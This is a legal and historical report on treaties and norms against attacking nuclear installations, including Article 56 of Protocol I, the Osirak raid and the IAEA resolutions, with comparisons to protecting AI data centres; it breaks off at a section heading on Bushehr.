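# Norms and agreements against attacking nuclear installations, and what they suggest for AI facilities

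## What makes an attack on a facility unlawful or stigmatized

A nuclear installation is any site that holds or processes nuclear fuel or large amounts of radioactive material, from power reactors to waste stores. Since 1977 states have tried to ban attacks on such sites, with partial success. The existing rules cover only some of the sites, and attackers have broken them more than once. No comparable rule specifically protects data centres, which house the networked servers that run cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI), and in March 2026 Iranian drones struck several in the Gulf. The nuclear record is an obvious precedent for protecting data centres, but how much of it applies to them is an open question.

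A legal rule or stigma might hold an attacker back, and either can exist without the other. An act is stigmatized when governments treat it as shameful no matter who commits it, so that states deny it, excuse it or leave it out of their plans.

### The facilities

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to make heat, which drives a turbine. After the chain reaction stops, the core still gives off heat, at about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and roughly half a per cent a day later, so pumps must keep water moving through it. Those pumps normally run on off-site power, meaning electricity from the grid, with diesel generators as a backup. An attacker could therefore cause a meltdown by cutting the power, without touching the reactor building. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power, and three cores melted.

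Research reactors are much smaller than power reactors, so damage to one would usually contaminate a smaller area. They produce neutrons for experiments and isotopes for medicine, often on a university campus or inside a city. Some designs are also good at making plutonium for weapons, which gives a rival a reason to attack them.

An enrichment plant typically spins uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to 3 to 5 per cent for most power reactors, or to about 90 per cent for bombs. The same centrifuges can do both. Uranium that has never been inside a reactor is only weakly radioactive, so the main danger to people near a bombed enrichment plant is toxic fluorine compounds. A spent-fuel store holds used fuel in pools of cooling water or, after some years, in dry casks. A full pool can contain more long-lived radioactive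 material than the reactor core next to it.

The sites that rivals are most tempted to attack are not the ones where an attack would most endanger bystanders. Hitting a spent-fuel pool brings little military gain and could cause terrible fallout. A worried rival most wants to destroy the enrichment plant, which would spread the least radiation if attacked.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, sets safety standards for nuclear sites and runs safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that checks whether anyone has diverted declared nuclear material to weapons. Operators report how much material they hold and where. Inspectors count and weigh it, take samples, and leave seals and cameras so that they would notice in time if a "significant quantity" went missing. For plutonium, that quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb would need. Safeguards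 can't stop a missile, but they give outsiders evidence about what goes on in a building, and a government that bombs an inspected site has to argue against that evidence.

A frontier training cluster is a data centre, or a linked group of them, with enough AI chips to train the most capable models. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers over weeks or months, while tens of thousands of chips or more exchange results. This takes dense wiring, heavy cooling and as much electricity as a city. An ordinary cloud data centre looks similar from outside but serves many unrelated customers, including banks and hospitals. The distinction can shift because the same chips can train a model one month and answer users' queries the next. No international agency inspects chips as the IAEA inspects plutonium. Wrecking a cluster would probably cause fire, local power problems and the loss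 of whatever services ran there, but it would release no radiation.

### Whether a state may use force, and what it may hit

Two bodies of law apply to an attack on any of these places. The United Nations Charter governs whether a state may use force (*jus ad bellum*). The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law (*jus in bello*), governs what the fighting parties may hit and how. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains in *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello* that the rules of conduct bind every party, regardless of whose cause is just. So a state fighting in lawful self-defence still breaks the law if it bombs a school, and an aggressor that destroys only enemy airbases may break none of the targeting rules even though it has broken the Charter.

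The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, with two exceptions, self-defence and UN authorisation (ICRC, 2017). Self-defence requires an armed attack, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. Lawyers still dispute whether it extends to pre-emptive action, according to RULAC's *Use of force*, a reference page on the law of armed conflict. In its judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice (1986) held that states have no right of "collective" armed response to wrongful acts that fall short of an armed attack. Building an enrichment plant or a training cluster is not an armed attack. A preventive strike, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability when no attack by that rival is imminent, therefore starts from a weak legal position whatever its target.

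Once fighting has begun, the law of armed conflict treats every object as either a military objective or a civilian object. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Anything else is a civilian object, and nobody may attack it. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains this definition, but it binds them as customary law, which arises when states follow a settled practice and believe it is obligatory.

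Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis of the March 2026 strikes, distinguishes a data centre that processes military intelligence, which contributes to military action, from one that only keeps personnel files on civilian park rangers, which does not. It also holds that past use is not enough to make a facility a target. A cluster that trained a language model an army later used in war is a target only if the cluster itself is in military use now or due to be. How much protection this gives is debatable, because a company that supplies an army with one model will probably be training the next.

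CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law from a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, gives the general rule that an object that normally serves civilians keeps its protection when there is doubt about its use. States differ over how firmly to apply this. France presumes civilian use whenever there is doubt, while Germany asks for a careful assessment first and applies the presumption only if substantive doubts remain. The difference matters in practice for data centres because an outsider can rarely tell whose work is running on which server.

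A dual-use object serves civilians and armed forces at the same time, like a power station that lights a city and also runs a munitions factory. If its military use meets the legal definition of a military objective, the whole object is a military objective. States disagree about whether a commander weighing the harm of an attack must count damage to the civilian part. In the American and Israeli view, as Just Security reports it, damage to the civilian part of an indivisible building does not count. The ICRC holds that it does. Under the American and Israeli view, an attacker could destroy a thousand hospital and bank servers to reach one rack of army servers in the same hall, and would have to justify only the consequences elsewhere.

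The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose an army plans its operations in a data centre that also supports a region's ambulance service. Foreseeable deaths from the loss of ambulances count against a strike, but frozen banking apps do not unless they lead to physical harm such as severe hunger. If the army keeps copies of its data at other sites, the strike brings less military advantage and can justify less civilian harm. Proportionality restrains an attack on a working reactor more than one on a data centre, because contamination is physical, foreseeable harm that the rule clearly covers, whereas lawyers have not settled whether a mere loss of service ever counts.

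Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm. If a cyber operation can cut the army's access to its files, a commander should choose that over a missile. Defenders, in turn, must keep military targets apart from civilians where they can, as South Korea did when it built a separate data centre for defence documents.

These rules cover both reactors and server halls, but Article 56 of the 1977 protocol adds a special limit for nuclear power stations because a breach could release radiation. Under the general rules, whether an attack is lawful depends on how the building was being used at the time and what the attacker knew about it, so no type of building is automatically off limits.

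### How a norm differs from a treaty

A treaty is a written text that binds the states that join it, while a norm can exist without a text or signatures. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and add that it carries a sense of "ought" that other rules can lack.

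The standard example of stigma is the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) describes this as a taboo, a particularly forceful kind of norm, and as a prohibition in fact rather than in law. The United States and other nuclear powers consistently voted against UN resolutions that declared use illegal. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The taboo therefore developed without the legal consent of the states it restrains. It also developed contrary to the expectations of senior American officials in the 1950s, who thought smaller nuclear weapons would soon count as conventional ones.

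Tannenwald also describes how military thinkers argued that the morality of a nuclear weapon depends on how it is used, and lost to opponents who wanted to rule out any use. A ban on any use can support a taboo because it is easy to tell whether a bomb is nuclear, which leaves little room for argument. The law on targets is closer to the losing position, because whether an attack is lawful depends on how the facility is used and on the circumstances. A stigma against striking data centres or enrichment plants would have to cover all of them, including those the law allows a belligerent to destroy. Tannenwald's earlier article, *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), suggested that the stigma on nuclear weapons may have shielded other weapons from criticism. Similarly, a strong rule against shelling reactors might make an attack on the substation that powers their pumps look acceptable.

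Treaties still help because, Finnemore and Sikkink argue, writing a norm into law settles what counts as a violation and gives states a procedure for punishing violations together. This can happen before or after the norm spreads. In their account, campaigners first persuade a few governments, many others follow quickly once about a third of all states have accepted the norm, and eventually people stop debating it. Some 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and more than 120 did by December. Which states join also matters. Britain and France made land mines, so their support counted for more than that of a country with none. For attacks on facilities, the states that matter most are those with the missiles, aircraft and hackers to carry them out.

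An established norm is not necessarily good. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that every norm seems right to the people who promote it, and that norms once supported slavery.

### Four signs of stigma

The work of Tannenwald and of Finnemore and Sikkink suggests four signs that attacks on a class of facility carry a stigma: attackers deny or excuse the act, third parties condemn it whoever did it, the attacker suffers consequences, and planners drop the option. A low number of attacks is not enough to show a stigma, because states may hold back for reasons unrelated to shame. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), a review chapter, lists several measures of norm strength that scholars use, among them legal form, compliance and agreement between states, and notes that they have often led to competing conclusions.

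A government's denials and excuses can show that it recognises a norm. When the United States explained why it still needed land mines in Korea, it revealed that it recognised the emerging norm against them; otherwise, Finnemore and Sikkink observe, it would have had nothing to explain. The content of an excuse also shows whether a government is challenging the rule. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had justified its conduct only as collective self-defence, an already accepted exception. The United States had claimed no new right to intervene, and the Court concluded that no such right existed. Similarly, a government that says its shell was aimed at the barracks next door does not challenge a rule against hitting reactors, but one that claims a right to destroy reactors does, and if enough others agree, the law may change. Vague norms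 make excuses easier, as Shannon (2000) found in *Norms are What States Make of Them*, a study of how leaders justify violations. And a denial may not reflect a norm at all, since a saboteur may deny everything simply to avoid retaliation.

Condemnation is stronger evidence of a norm when it comes from the attacker's allies. If each bloc denounces only the other bloc's strikes, that shows rivalry and little else. In November 1950, during the Korean War, President Truman let slip at a press conference that atomic weapons were under active consideration. Clement Attlee, prime minister of Britain, America's closest ally, hurried to Washington to discuss it.

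The penalty for an attacker might be sanctions, lost allies or a damaged reputation. It is the hardest of the four to isolate, since a state that bombs a reactor is usually doing other things that would earn it sanctions anyway. Evidence of stigma would be an extra penalty for this particular act, and a fair measure of it is the difference in reaction to two attacks that do equal physical damage. A State Department officer described such a difference in 1950, when he warned that atomic and conventional bombing might achieve identical military results, yet "the effect on world opinion will be vastly different".

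The best evidence of stigma comes from records of internal planning, which usually become public decades later. Tannenwald examines who had to justify their position when American leaders discussed using nuclear weapons. In 1945 it was the few officials who had doubts. During the Korean War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about world opinion, but they also thought the stockpile was too small and good targets too few. During the Vietnam War and the 1991 Gulf War, leaders gave nuclear use little serious thought, although neither enemy could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Tannenwald interprets this as a taboo taking hold. The public may not share it. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judged it largely by military usefulness. Both findings could be right, since one concerns leaders and the other the public, but together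 they suggest that restraint depends a good deal on who is in office.

Tannenwald chose cases without a risk of nuclear retaliation because fear of retaliation could explain restraint without any role for stigma. Nuclear installations present the same difficulty. An attacker that spares a working reactor may be afraid of radiological spillover, the contamination that can drift onto its own troops, its own territory or a neighbour it would rather not provoke. Better tests of stigma are sites where that fear is weak, such as a reactor without fuel, an enrichment plant far from any border, or any data centre.

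## The 1977 Geneva Protocol and the danger of released radiation

In June 1977 a diplomatic conference in Geneva adopted two additional protocols to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, Protocol I for wars between states and Protocol II for civil wars. Article 56 of Protocol I restricts attacks on dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations", because damaging them can release water or radioactive material, which the protocol calls "dangerous forces". When British bombers breached the Möhne dam in Germany in 1943, the flood killed more than a thousand people, many of them forced labourers.

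Article 56 protects these works because attacking them could release dangerous forces, regardless of their value. A coal-fired station can matter as much to a city as a nuclear one, but Article 56 leaves it, like any data centre, to the general rules. Zeith and Giorgou (2022), two legal advisers at the ICRC, note in their guide *Dangerous forces* that the largest nuclear plants supply millions of households. The loss of that electricity alone would not trigger the ban.

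### How a damaged reactor contaminates land

A running reactor fills its fuel with fission products, the radioactive fragments of split uranium atoms. If an attack stops the cooling, the water around the fuel boils away, the metal tubes that hold the fuel burst, and the fuel melts. The fragments that vaporise most easily escape first. *Radionuclide releases from severe accidents at nuclear power plants* reports that American regulators long assumed a worst case in which all the noble gases, half the iodine and 1 per cent of everything else leave the core. Most power reactors have a thick containment building to hold the vapour in, but bombs may have cracked it, and fighting may keep repair crews away. Wind carries whatever gets out, and rain brings it down in patches that nobody can map beforehand. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days.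 Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half, so it is the main reason people cannot return to contaminated land.

The largest release on record came from Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986. A reactor without a full containment building exploded and burned for about ten days, releasing several per cent of its radioactive inventory, according to *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk*. Roughly 30 per cent of its caesium-137 escaped. The authorities moved about 116,000 people in 1986 and some 220,000 more in later years. Around 10,000 square kilometres received enough caesium to need strict controls. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and the affected governments projected up to 4,000 eventual cancer deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. Estimates that cover all of Europe are higher.

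In 1980, Ramberg's *Destruction of Nuclear Energy Facilities in War* warned that conventional explosives could cause releases that contaminate thousands of square miles. Chernobyl later contaminated 10,000 square kilometres, about 4,000 square miles, which supports the book's estimate of the area. The publisher's summary puts the possible deaths at tens or even hundreds of thousands, far above the UN agencies' projection for Chernobyl. A plume over a large, unevacuated city might do much more harm than Chernobyl did, so the higher figure is conceivable, but as an extreme case.

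*Catastrophic Releases of Radioactivity*, a 1981 Scientific American article by the physicists Steven Fetter and Kosta Tsipis, seems to point the other way. It concluded that the worst conceivable reactor accident would be far less destructive than a nuclear weapon, even counting only the weapon's radiation. Both studies can be right, because fallout from a bomb is most intense in the first hours and fades quickly, whereas a reactor core has been accumulating caesium for years and holds roughly 50 times as much as a megaton of fission produces. Wrecking a reactor is a poor way to kill people quickly, but it can contaminate land for decades. Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which Ramberg quotes, thought that if nuclear power had been widespread during the Second World War, parts of central Europe would probably still have been uninhabitable in the 1970s.

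### What an attacker may not do

Article 56 forbids attacking any of these works, even if it is a military objective, when the attack "may cause" a release and "consequent severe losses among the civilian population". The ban also covers other military objectives at the site or nearby, such as a tank beside the turbine hall, if hitting them carries the same risk. It also forbids reprisals, so a state may not bomb an enemy's reactor in response to the enemy breaching its dam.

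Unlike the rule of proportionality, Article 56 does not let a bigger military advantage justify more civilian harm. Zeith and Giorgou read the ban as absolute once an attacker can foresee that the strike may cause a release and that the release may cause severe losses. They say the attacker must establish that the risk is absent, given the weapon, the plant's condition, staffing and off-site power, and the number of people living nearby. They advise against attacking without that information. An attacker cannot defend a strike on the grounds that the containment held. Carlson (2022), in *Prohibition of military attacks on nuclear facilities*, calls that argument a distortion, because the test is what the attack might have caused.

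The protocol does not define "severe" civilian losses. Zeith and Giorgou include deaths from contaminated food and water and from illnesses that kill years later. Chernobyl, the worst release in history, quickly killed about 30 people, all of them workers or firefighters. If only those deaths counted, an attacker could argue that even Chernobyl did not cause severe civilian losses, but that argument fails once later cancers are included.

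### When a power station loses its protection

A nuclear station loses this special protection only if it supplies electricity "in regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. A similar exception applies to military objectives near the station. Zeith and Giorgou interpret each adjective narrowly. In their reading, occasional supply is not regular, and support is significant only if it has a real and sizeable effect on operations. Direct support must reach the operations themselves, so a station does not lose its protection by powering an arms factory or feeding a national grid that the army also uses.

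Nearly all large reactors feed a shared grid, so on this reading the exception would rarely apply. It might cover a reactor with a dedicated line to a naval base that is launching attacks. Even then, the attacker would have to consider cutting the line instead, or giving a warning with a deadline.

Because of this exception, a closed plant can, oddly, have firmer protection than a working one. Arsenal's *The Yale Law School Report*, a legal study of Russian military activity at Chernobyl, points out that the plant stopped generating electricity in 2000. It could not have been supplying power to any army, so the exception could not apply, although radioactive material remained on the site.

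### Weapons, signs and further agreements

The side that holds a plant also has duties. Under Article 56 it must "endeavour to avoid" placing military objectives nearby. This is weaker than a flat ban because a plant may already stand beside a strategic bridge, or the front may move towards it. The holder may station guards and air defences there if they serve only to repel attacks on the plant and their weapons are suited only to that purpose. This is hard to apply, as Zeith and Giorgou acknowledge, because a gun crew may not be able to tell whether an aircraft is heading for the reactor or flying past. If the crew shoots at a passing aircraft, it may draw fire onto the plant.

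States may mark protected works with three bright orange circles in a row, but an unmarked station has the same protection. A state that wants its enemy to spare a plant can also pass on the coordinates through an intermediary such as the ICRC. Deliberately misusing the sign, for instance to disguise an ammunition depot, can be a war crime.

The article also urges warring parties to make further agreements. For example, they can set up a demilitarised zone around a plant, either in peacetime or during the fighting. Further agreements can also cover facilities that are not on the protocol's short list. India and Pakistan's 1988 pact also covers research reactors and enrichment plants, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*.

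### Civil wars, war crimes and custom

Article 15 of Protocol II applies the ban on attacking the works themselves to civil wars, but leaves out the exception for power supply. On paper, a government fighting rebels therefore has less freedom to strike a reactor than one fighting a foreign army.

Article 85 of Protocol I lists grave breaches, which are war crimes whose suspects a state must prosecute or hand over for trial. An attack on a nuclear power station is a grave breach if the attacker acts wilfully, knows that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm, and does cause death or serious injury. This is much narrower than the prohibition in Article 56, so a commander who shells a working reactor without causing a release has probably violated Article 56 but not committed a grave breach.

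Customary law also applies to states that never joined the protocols. *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)*, from the ICRC's study of custom by Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), finds that anyone who attacks these works must take "particular care" to avoid a release and severe civilian losses. Rule 42 holds in both international and civil wars, but it permits an attack on a power station that qualifies as a military objective. In effect, commanders must apply the ordinary rules on proportionality and precautions with the radiological danger in mind.

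### Which states have joined

By mid-2020, 174 states had joined Protocol I and 169 had joined Protocol II, according to the ICRC's *Information on the Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions*. Several of the states most likely to attack a nuclear site, or to suffer such an attack, have joined neither. The Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, shows that Russia ratified Protocol I in September 1989 and Ukraine in January 1990. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but have not ratified it, and Israel and India have not signed it. Overheid.nl's register for Protocol II shows the same pattern for all seven states. Russia withdrew its acceptance of Protocol I's fact-finding commission in 2019, but Carlson notes that its other obligations under the protocol continue.

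Article 56 therefore governs the war between Russia and Ukraine as treaty law, but not a war between Iran and Israel or the United States, or one between India and Pakistan. Membership on one side is not enough, so the United Arab Emirates, which joined Protocol I in 1983 and has a nuclear power station at Barakah, has no treaty claim against Iran under Article 56.

Carlson argues that the United States, Iran and Pakistan, as signatories, must still refrain from acts that would defeat the protocol's purpose. This is doubtful for the United States, because the duty lapses when a signatory makes clear that it will not ratify. President Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that the United States would not ratify Protocol I.

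### A power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant

The drafters wrote Article 56 of Protocol I with operating power reactors that feed a civilian grid in mind. If all the states involved have joined the protocol, the article forbids a strike on the reactor building or the cooling pumps, because such a strike could clearly cause a release of radiation. A small strike on an empty office at the edge of the site might fall outside the article if the attacker could be sure that nothing vital would fail, but the general ban on attacking civilian objects would still apply.

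Article 56 does not cover an unfuelled research reactor, because it generates no electricity for the grid and contains no fission products to release. Loading fuel would create a hazard, but the article would still not apply because the reactor would not be a generating station. Whether an enemy could lawfully attack it would then depend on the general rules that apply to any laboratory.

An enrichment plant also falls outside the Protocol's special protection for nuclear power stations, because it generates no power. The general rules on attacks still apply, and the civilian harm an attacker must weigh would come mainly from toxic gas.

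Article 56 leaves out enrichment plants, which fits the hazard rationale, but it also leaves out places where a release could be terrible. For Ramberg, the greatest environmental concerns are reactors, spent-fuel stores, reprocessing plants (which chemically separate plutonium and uranium from used fuel), and stores of plutonium and high-level waste. Ramberg describes the rest of the fuel cycle as relatively low in radiation. From Ramberg's list, Article 56 covers only reactors that generate electricity and the fuel and waste kept at power stations. According to Carlson, the negotiators at first meant nuclear power stations as an example and then could not agree to include other facilities. In line with the hazard rationale, the ICRC recommends also applying the rule to chemical plants and oil refineries.

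*From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (2026), an article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, suggests grading sites by danger. Working power stations, densely packed pools of hot spent fuel and some reprocessing and waste sites would rank highest, while many research reactors and dry casks would rank lower. This reflects the physical danger better than a list of building types does. But it would be harder to apply, because the danger from a pool depends on how full it is and how long the fuel has cooled, and an enemy may not know either.

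### Too permissive or too strict

A Völkerrechtsblog article argues that a government could stretch the words "regular, significant and direct" in the exception for military power supply to cover a plant that is merely occupied or strategically important. It proposes requiring evidence about the particular facility and a written assessment before any strike. Carlson sees a contradiction, because the exception may permit an attack that causes severe civilian losses, yet the same article of the Protocol preserves all other civilian protections. Zeith and Giorgou reconcile the two by arguing that the exception lifts only the special ban. The attack must still satisfy proportionality, and they find it hard to imagine that one that spread contamination could do so. This reading is legally sound, but it leaves the attacker to judge a harm that depends on the weather and may take decades to appear.

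Armed forces have objected to the main ban. In the late 1980s Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, complained that it applied however important the target was and however much care the attacker took. His complaint is a serious one, since an unconditional ban would reward a government that ran its war from a reactor. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which NPEC's *What Is America's Obligation to Avert Targeting Power Reactors* quotes, treats electrical power stations as generally important enough to be military objectives.

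Britain and France shared the concern but joined Protocol I, in 1998 and 2001. Each declared that it could not guarantee absolute protection to installations that contribute to an enemy's war effort. Britain promised to take due precautions and to require authorisation at a high level of command for any direct attack. These two nuclear-armed states have thus accepted Article 56 on terms close to the weaker customary rule.

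## Osirak, the IAEA resolutions and later strikes on reactors, 1980–2007

Iranian and Israeli aircraft each bombed the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre near Baghdad, where France was building Iraq a 40-megawatt research reactor known as Osirak. The first attack came little more than three years after states adopted Protocol I. Article 56 of the protocol did not protect Osirak, because it was an unfuelled research reactor and neither Iraq nor its attackers had joined the protocol.

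### Two raids on one reactor

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. Eight days later, four Iranian Phantom jets hit the Tuwaitha reactor site, damaging pipes, a cooling tower and several laboratories but doing the reactor little harm. The political scientist Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the jets struck on their way home from another bombing raid, which suggests that the attack was opportunistic and not part of a plan to destroy Iraq's nuclear programme. According to other accounts, the Iranians deliberately avoided the reactor for fear of spreading radiation. Hardly anyone objected to the raid. Iraq did not raise it at the UN or the IAEA that year, though it would have had good reason to publicise it if bombing a reactor site had already carried a stigma.

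On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the Osirak reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann. Israel was not taking part in the Iran–Iraq war, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards.

The Israeli government claimed self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. It said that the reactor was about to start up, that Iraq meant to use it to make nuclear weapons, and that Israel would be their main target. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs". Iraq had no bomb and was not about to attack, so the raid was a preventive strike and hard to justify under Article 51.

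Begin also said that Israel attacked when it did because bombing the reactor once it was running would have covered Baghdad in radiation, which no Israeli government could contemplate. David Ivry, who commanded the air force, later described the loading of uranium as the red line. These statements are fair evidence that Israeli leaders felt obliged to avoid a radioactive release, but the same concern gave them a deadline for attacking. If a rule protects reactors only because of what they might release, a worried rival has a reason to strike before the fuel is loaded.

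### Resolution 487 and the penalties at the IAEA

The UN Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously on 19 June 1981 to condemn the raid. *Resolution 487 (1981)* described it as a "clear violation of the Charter" and a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards and held that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. Britain, speaking for the European Community, rejected Israel's claim of self-defence.

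The Council's members stressed that Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) since 1970. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection. Israel had not joined the treaty and had bombed a site that the inspectors had vouched for. If inspection doesn't protect a country from attack, the country has less reason to accept inspectors. This objection differed from the one behind Article 56, and the resolution doesn't mention radiation.

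The United States was Israel's closest ally, so its condemnation of the Osirak strike suggests a norm against such attacks, though its penalties were milder than its condemnation. The Reagan administration temporarily withheld four F-16 fighters. Defence secretary Caspar Weinberger had wanted much more, including pressure on Israel to join the NPT and compensate Iraq.

Iraq led a campaign to suspend Israel's membership in the IAEA. The United States and other Western countries prevented the suspension in 1981 after weeks of lobbying, according to *Israel Escapes IAEA Suspension This Year* (1981), a State Department report. The General Conference, the agency's annual meeting of all members, instead described the raid as an attack on the agency itself and immediately cut off technical assistance to Israel, as recorded in the IAEA's *Military Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre* (1981).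 It also agreed to consider suspension a year later if Israel had not complied with Resolution 487.

Israel had not complied by then, and on the morning of 24 September 1982 the Conference took up the motion to suspend it. Few delegates defended the raid. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1983), Belgium called it an act of international piracy but opposed suspension. The American delegate pointed out that the agency's Statute allows suspension only of a member that has "persistently violated" it, and only when the Board of Governors, the agency's smaller executive body, recommends it. He argued that one raid was not a persistent violation and that the Board had made no such recommendation. The European Community's members added that UN bodies cannot work unless every state belongs. Iraq's delegate replied that the Statute does not mention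 universal membership, and that the clause on suspension would be meaningless if the Conference could never use it. The motion failed, with 43 votes in favour, 27 against and 16 abstentions, because it needed 47 votes for a two-thirds majority.

That afternoon Iraq proposed instead that the Conference reject the Israeli delegation's credentials, which required only a simple majority. Its stated grounds were Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights and Jerusalem and its occupation of the West Bank and Gaza. The vote tied at 40 to 40, so the proposal failed. Then the delegate of Madagascar said that he had been present and wanted to vote yes. The agency's legal director advised counting his vote, and the president of the Conference agreed. The Americans appealed against that ruling and lost, and the proposal passed by 41 to 40. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth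 Plenary Meeting* (1983), the British, American and Italian delegations walked out, and the American delegate announced that his government would reassess its support for the agency.

This was a light penalty for bombing a reactor. The session closed at the same sitting, so Israel lost its seat only for the last part of one afternoon. The grounds were territorial, and the draft of the failed suspension motion (IAEA, 1982) had also cited the occupation of Lebanon, so it is hard to separate anger about the reactor from anger about Israel's other actions. The agency probably suffered more than Israel did. By November the United States had curtailed its presence there, as the UN General Assembly heard when it received the agency's annual report. The Americans came back, but in September 1985 they threatened to suspend their activities again if the Conference barred Israel, the Los Angeles Times'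 *The World* (1985) reported. Israel was refusing at the time to promise not to attack its neighbours' nuclear facilities.

### Attacks "in violation of the Charter"

In November 1982 the United States proposed that the General Assembly replace a statement about Israel with a general one, that any military attack on peaceful nuclear facilities "in violation of the Charter" seriously threatened the IAEA's work (UN General Assembly, *73rd Plenary Meeting*, 1982). Iraq proposed a version that named Israel's threat to repeat the raid, added "any other armed attack against such facilities", and left out the words about the Charter.

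With those words included, the Assembly would have criticised only attacks that were already unlawful. The statement would not have applied to a state that bombed a reactor in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. It would still have covered Osirak, since the United States had itself voted that the raid broke the Charter. Iraq's version allowed no such exceptions, but it called attacks a threat to the agency's work and did not say that they were illegal.

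The Assembly chose Iraq's version by 116 votes to 2, with Israel and the United States against. The president had read the text aloud with the American phrase still in it, so delegates argued over what they had just voted for. The final vote on Iraq's amendments, without the phrase, was 122 to 2. Most Western European states voted for the amendments and then abstained on the resolution as a whole, complaining that Iraq had brought politics into a routine text about the agency's annual report. The American delegate said that his country would have voted for the resolution if it had not singled out one member.

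In *Resolution 38/9* (1983), the UN General Assembly condemned Israel's continued refusal to carry out Resolution 487 and demanded that Israel withdraw its threat to destroy nuclear facilities in Iraq and elsewhere. The Assembly was still passing decisions under the same agenda item in December 1999, eighteen years after the raid.

### What the General Conference declared

The IAEA's members tried to write a general rule against attacking nuclear installations. *Prohibition of All Armed Attacks Against Nuclear Installations Devoted to Peaceful Purposes* (1991), a report by the agency's director general, reprints four resolutions that the General Conference adopted between 1983 and 1990. The Conference later added a decision, *Prohibition of armed attack or threat of attack against nuclear installations* (2009).

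| Text | What the Conference declared | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| RES/407, October 1983 | States should explicitly prohibit all armed attacks | Installations "devoted to peaceful purposes" |
| RES/444, September 1985 | Any armed attack or threat violates the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA's Statute | Facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" |
| RES/475, September 1987 | States need to prohibit attacks, because a release could have grave effects across borders | Installations that could release radioactivity |
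| RES/533, September 1990 | An attack or threat would oblige the Security Council to act immediately | Safeguarded facilities, working or under construction |
| DEC/13, September 2009 | Nothing new; it noted RES/444 and RES/533 and recorded a discussion | Nuclear installations, working or under construction |

Protocol I protects nuclear power stations but not other nuclear installations, and in RES/407 the delegates addressed that gap. They declared that states should prohibit attacks, thereby conceding that no existing rule did so for these other sites. Two years later, in RES/444, they went much further and declared that any attack already violates the principles of international law. In the same resolution they urged members to adopt binding rules against such attacks, which seems unnecessary if the law already forbids them. A charitable reading is that the Charter restricts going to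 war, and the delegates wanted a rule that would also apply once a war had begun.

RES/475 is the closest of the five to Article 56 because it justifies a ban by the release of radiation. That reasoning does not protect an unfuelled reactor like Osirak. The Conference dealt with its dispute with Israel in a separate resolution, which passed the same day by 48 votes to 29 with 12 abstentions (IAEA, 1987). That may be why the delegates could limit RES/475 to technical matters.

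The Conference offered a clearer test in RES/533, because anyone can find out whether a facility is under IAEA safeguards. The resolution also covers reactors under construction, which removes the incentive to strike before fuelling. But it leaves out some dangerous sites. Israel's reactor at Dimona was running without safeguards, so a missile there could have spread radiation without falling under RES/533.

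RES/407 and RES/444 are limited to facilities for "peaceful purposes", so a government that believes a rival's reactor is for making bombs, as Israel said of Osirak, can accept both resolutions in full and still attack it. The Conference's response was to rely on inspection, and in RES/444 and RES/533 it described the agency's safeguards as a reliable means of verifying peaceful use. An attacker then has to dispute the inspectors' findings, but it can still do so, as Israel did.

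None of the five texts is binding. The agency's Statute lets the General Conference make recommendations to members but not laws for them, so the drafters used verbs such as "urges", "considers" and "appeals". They left the binding rule to other bodies, chiefly the disarmament conference in Geneva, whose members never agreed on one. Resolutions can still help to form customary law if states also behave as though the rule existed. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice treated states' support for General Assembly resolutions as evidence of what they believed the law to be. State practice on attacks against reactors, however, contradicted such a rule. In 2025, forty years after RES/444, Iran was still asking the Conference for a resolution against attacks, submitting a draft after strikes on its own sites.

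### Iraq bombs Bushehr

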